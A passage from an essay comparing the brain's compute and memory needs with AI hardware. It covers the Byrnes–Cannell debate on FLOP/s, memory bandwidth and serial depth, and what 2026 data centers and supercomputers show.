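Jacob Cannell, who wrote the essay on the brain's efficiency discussed earlier, replies that such comparisons leave out the extra time and energy of fetching distant data. A parallel algorithm may do somewhat more arithmetic but use less energy overall, because it keeps its data nearby. He points out that a CPU with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores and runs at a clock speed not much higher than a GPU's, while a GPU with as many transistors has tens of thousands of arithmetic units. Chip designers have had little success in using extra transistors to increase serial speed.

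He also calculates that a parallel machine 10 centimeters square could in principle do 10^16 times as many operations per second as a serial one. This figure assumes that every square nanometer is a processor, a density no real machine comes close to.

Cannell's reply is a good argument against a purely serial machine, but Byrnes proposed adding a small serial part to a parallel one. A chip has time for that, since 1,000 serial steps would take 0.4 milliseconds even if each had to wait 0.4 microseconds for main memory, and a person needs 150 milliseconds to recognize an animal in a photograph. Whether any useful algorithm would take advantage of these serial steps is still unknown, and that question can't be answered from Cannell's physical argument.

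### How much memory a human-level AI needs

Byrnes also argued that a gaming PC could probably run a human-level AI after a few years of work on the algorithms. His example was the RTX 4090, which does 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s and reads 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory.

For the arithmetic, he starts from the low end of Carlsmith's ranges, with 10^14 synapses, about 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit. He thinks the true requirement could be much lower, because a program can use the brain's methods without imitating its parts. An emulator that perfectly reproduced the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at about 3 megahertz, required a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. One critic answered that learning involves slow, complicated changes inside each part of a neuron, and put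 the requirement at 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s in total.

The argument with Cannell was mainly about memory. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. GPT-3 would compress to perhaps 100 gigabytes and holds perhaps 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person, so that tenth would hold about 1 gigabyte. The RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second. Byrnes adds that people don't search everything they know with each thought, since they often need a reminder to recall something.

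On this view, most of the brain's 10^14 synapses hold copies of the same information. The visual cortex, for example, can't share one set of weights across the visual field, so it repeats them for each part of the field.

Cannell disputes both parts of the argument. The RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only when multiplying dense matrices, but the brain's connections are sparse. A dense matrix with zeros for the missing connections would have 10^15 entries for 10^14 synapses. Updating those entries 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. A program could skip the zeros, but it would then have to read about one byte per operation. At 10^14 operations per second, that takes the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. Storage is a bigger obstacle than he suggests here, because 10^14 bytes would fill about 4,200 cards with 24 gigabytes each.

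He also argues that the amount of information in a brain doesn't determine the size of an efficient circuit. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but computing a single point requires every weight. A tree or hash table takes much more memory but finds the same point after looking at a few entries. On this view, the brain uses a large, sparse circuit because doing so saves energy and operations, and compressing the circuit to 10 gigabytes would make it slower.

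Byrnes replied that the brain should then do more thinking per operation than a language model, and he doubts that it does. He compared one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which he put at 3×10^11 FLOP, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that is 3×10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell used 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain and 8×10^11 FLOP for GPT-3, and concluded that the two amounts of computation are equal within the uncertainty.

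Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 is too low. A forward pass takes two FLOP for each of 175 billion weights, and a backward pass takes about twice that, so the total is about 10^12 FLOP per token. GPT-3 then uses either a third as many operations as the cortex or three times as many, depending on whose brain figure is right. The comparison also assumes that one token is equivalent to about 0.3 seconds of thought, so it is only weak evidence for either side.

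Cannell then argued instead that the brain is large because a large network learns from less data. He estimates that the language areas of the brain need perhaps 100 times less training data than GPT-3 did. Byrnes called this coherent but mostly wrong. He expects that keeping track of many unlikely hypotheses matters in well under 1% of synaptic events, and that an AI could use a compact summary of its main beliefs the rest of the time. He lowered his confidence slightly after Cannell's criticism, and later allowed for 100 gigabytes instead of 10. He said the change hardly affected his conclusions. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in an RTX 4090's memory, and the card could read that much only ten times per second.

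Byrnes and Cannell disagree in large part because they ask different questions. Byrnes asks how little hardware the best possible algorithm could use, while Cannell asks how much is needed to run a circuit like the brain's. Experience with language models supports Cannell's claim that bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits a single copy of a large network. It also supports Byrnes's claim that a program can hold much human knowledge in far less than 10^14 bytes.

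#### Could a brain-sized network run faster?

In Cannell's example, 1,000 GPUs hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it. He concludes that a million GPUs would run a million copies at the speed of a human brain, but couldn't instead run one set of copies a thousand times faster.

This claim is too strong, though he is right that the speedup would be small for the cost. Suppose the network has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 one-byte weights and takes 100 steps per second of brain time. On 1,250 H100s, reading the weights takes 24 milliseconds per step, so the network runs 2.4 times slower than a brain. A million H100s could read them in 30 microseconds, more than 300 times faster than needed to match a brain's speed.

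Communication between the chips is a worse problem. Each chip now has 10^8 incoming connections, and if the wiring is random, nearly all of them come from different neurons. Receiving one byte from each takes 2 milliseconds at 0.05 TB/s. The neural network can therefore run at most five times faster than a brain, even with 800 times as many chips as it needs to store the weights. Sparse activity or more local wiring would raise this limit, as in the budget for simulating a brain.

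### Width, depth and iterations

A reader of Carlsmith's report proposed replacing the single FLOP/s figure with the size and shape of the computation graph, described by its width, its depth and the number of iterations. In the reader's example, a human-sized brain at normal speed and a hamster's brain running 1,000 times faster would have similar FLOP/s ratings, but nobody would expect them to have the same abilities.

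The table applies this to three computations, assuming that a hamster's brain is a thousandth the size of a human's, that a brain makes ten passes per second of ten steps each, and that the language model uses 10^11 FLOP per token.

| Computation | Width (operations per step) | Depth (steps per pass) | Iterations | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 1 second | 10^13 | 10 | 10 | 10^15 |
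| Hamster brain sped up 1,000 times, 1 second | 10^10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10^15 |
| 100-layer language model, 10,000 tokens | 10^9 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^15 |

If each iteration must wait for the previous one, the human brain takes 100 steps in sequence, the hamster brain 100,000 and the language model a million. A machine with 10^13 arithmetic units could use all of them on the human brain, but only one in 10,000 of them on a single stream from the language model.

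According to the proposal, the graph is a more stable measure than FLOP/s. An old arcade game can run on its original circuits, on a reconfigurable chip or in a software emulator. These versions use very different numbers of operations, but the proposal's author expects their underlying graphs to look similar. Using the graph is a reasonable way to separate a task from the overheads of a particular machine.

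The three numbers still depend on the algorithm. A running total and a parallel scan compute the same answers with very different graphs, and the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind would have a narrower and deeper graph than the brain's. The brain's own depth is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and how to divide its activity into passes is a matter of choice. The estimate should also state whether the iterations depend on one another, because a model must generate a thousand tokens of one answer in order but can generate a thousand answers to different users in parallel. The three numbers also leave out memory and distance, so a hardware estimate would need at least the number of bytes stored and the number moved at each step.

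### What the machines of 2026 show

If FLOP/s is the only requirement, developers have passed all of Carlsmith's figures. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's count for November 2026, which puts the combined computing power of the largest known AI data centers at 15.8 million H100s. The two biggest sites account for 2.1 million of these, or about 2×10^21 FLOP/s at 10^15 FLOP/s per H100. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that half that amount, 10^21 FLOP/s, would be too little.

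The abilities of today's AI systems can't show that his estimates were wrong, because he estimated how much arithmetic would be enough with the right software. A system that uses more hardware and still falls short of human performance may have worse software. A system that matched people at every task on much less hardware would show that the estimates were higher than necessary, but that much arithmetic would still be enough.

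*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, recommends comparing AIs with people by total throughput instead of clock speed. It estimates humanity's total at 8×10^24 FLOP/s, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s for each of eight billion people. The data centers in Epoch AI's count have about 0.2% of that. The essay suggests that if AIs did far more operations per second than all people combined, their thinking would be faster in an important sense. But the gain would be in throughput rather than latency.

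According to Erdil's estimates in the previous section, Llama 3.1 405B can generate a single stream of text at up to 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s. The arithmetic takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of one H100's rating, so an estimate based on FLOP/s alone would understate the number of chips needed by a factor of almost 500.

LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, shows a similar gap on standard tests. TOP500 (2026) lists it at 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, which solves dense systems of equations and reuses each number many times. On HPCG, which solves sparse systems and does little arithmetic per byte, the machine reached 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, close to the HPCG speed. The match is partly luck, but HPCG would clearly have been a better guide to that simulation's speed than HPL.

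Few new machines of this kind are appearing. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reports that the top ten didn't change between June and November and that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The newest chips are going to AI data centers instead. TOP500, quoted by ITPro, describes this as a shift from capability systems, which are built to run the largest single problems, to capacity systems, which mostly run many smaller jobs at once. A count of H100 equivalents measures capacity reasonably well, but it doesn't show how large or fast a single brain-sized network could be.

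The sizes of current models fall between Byrnes's and Cannell's memory estimates. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, ten times Byrnes's revised figure and a hundredth of Cannell's. This doesn't refute either estimate, since Byrnes expects years of further improvement and Cannell can point to how much more data such models need than a person does.

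Current models offer some evidence that serial speed is useful. NVIDIA's Groq system can write 5,000 tokens of reasoning in about 1.5 seconds. Even a model with only 50 layers would take 250,000 layer steps in a row in that time, while a chain of neurons could take between 30 and 500. Longer reasoning improves answers on many tasks, so these models already benefit from chains of steps that no brain could complete so quickly. But they reread large parts of their weights for every token, so they aren't yet evidence of the savings in memory traffic or total operations that Byrnes had in mind.
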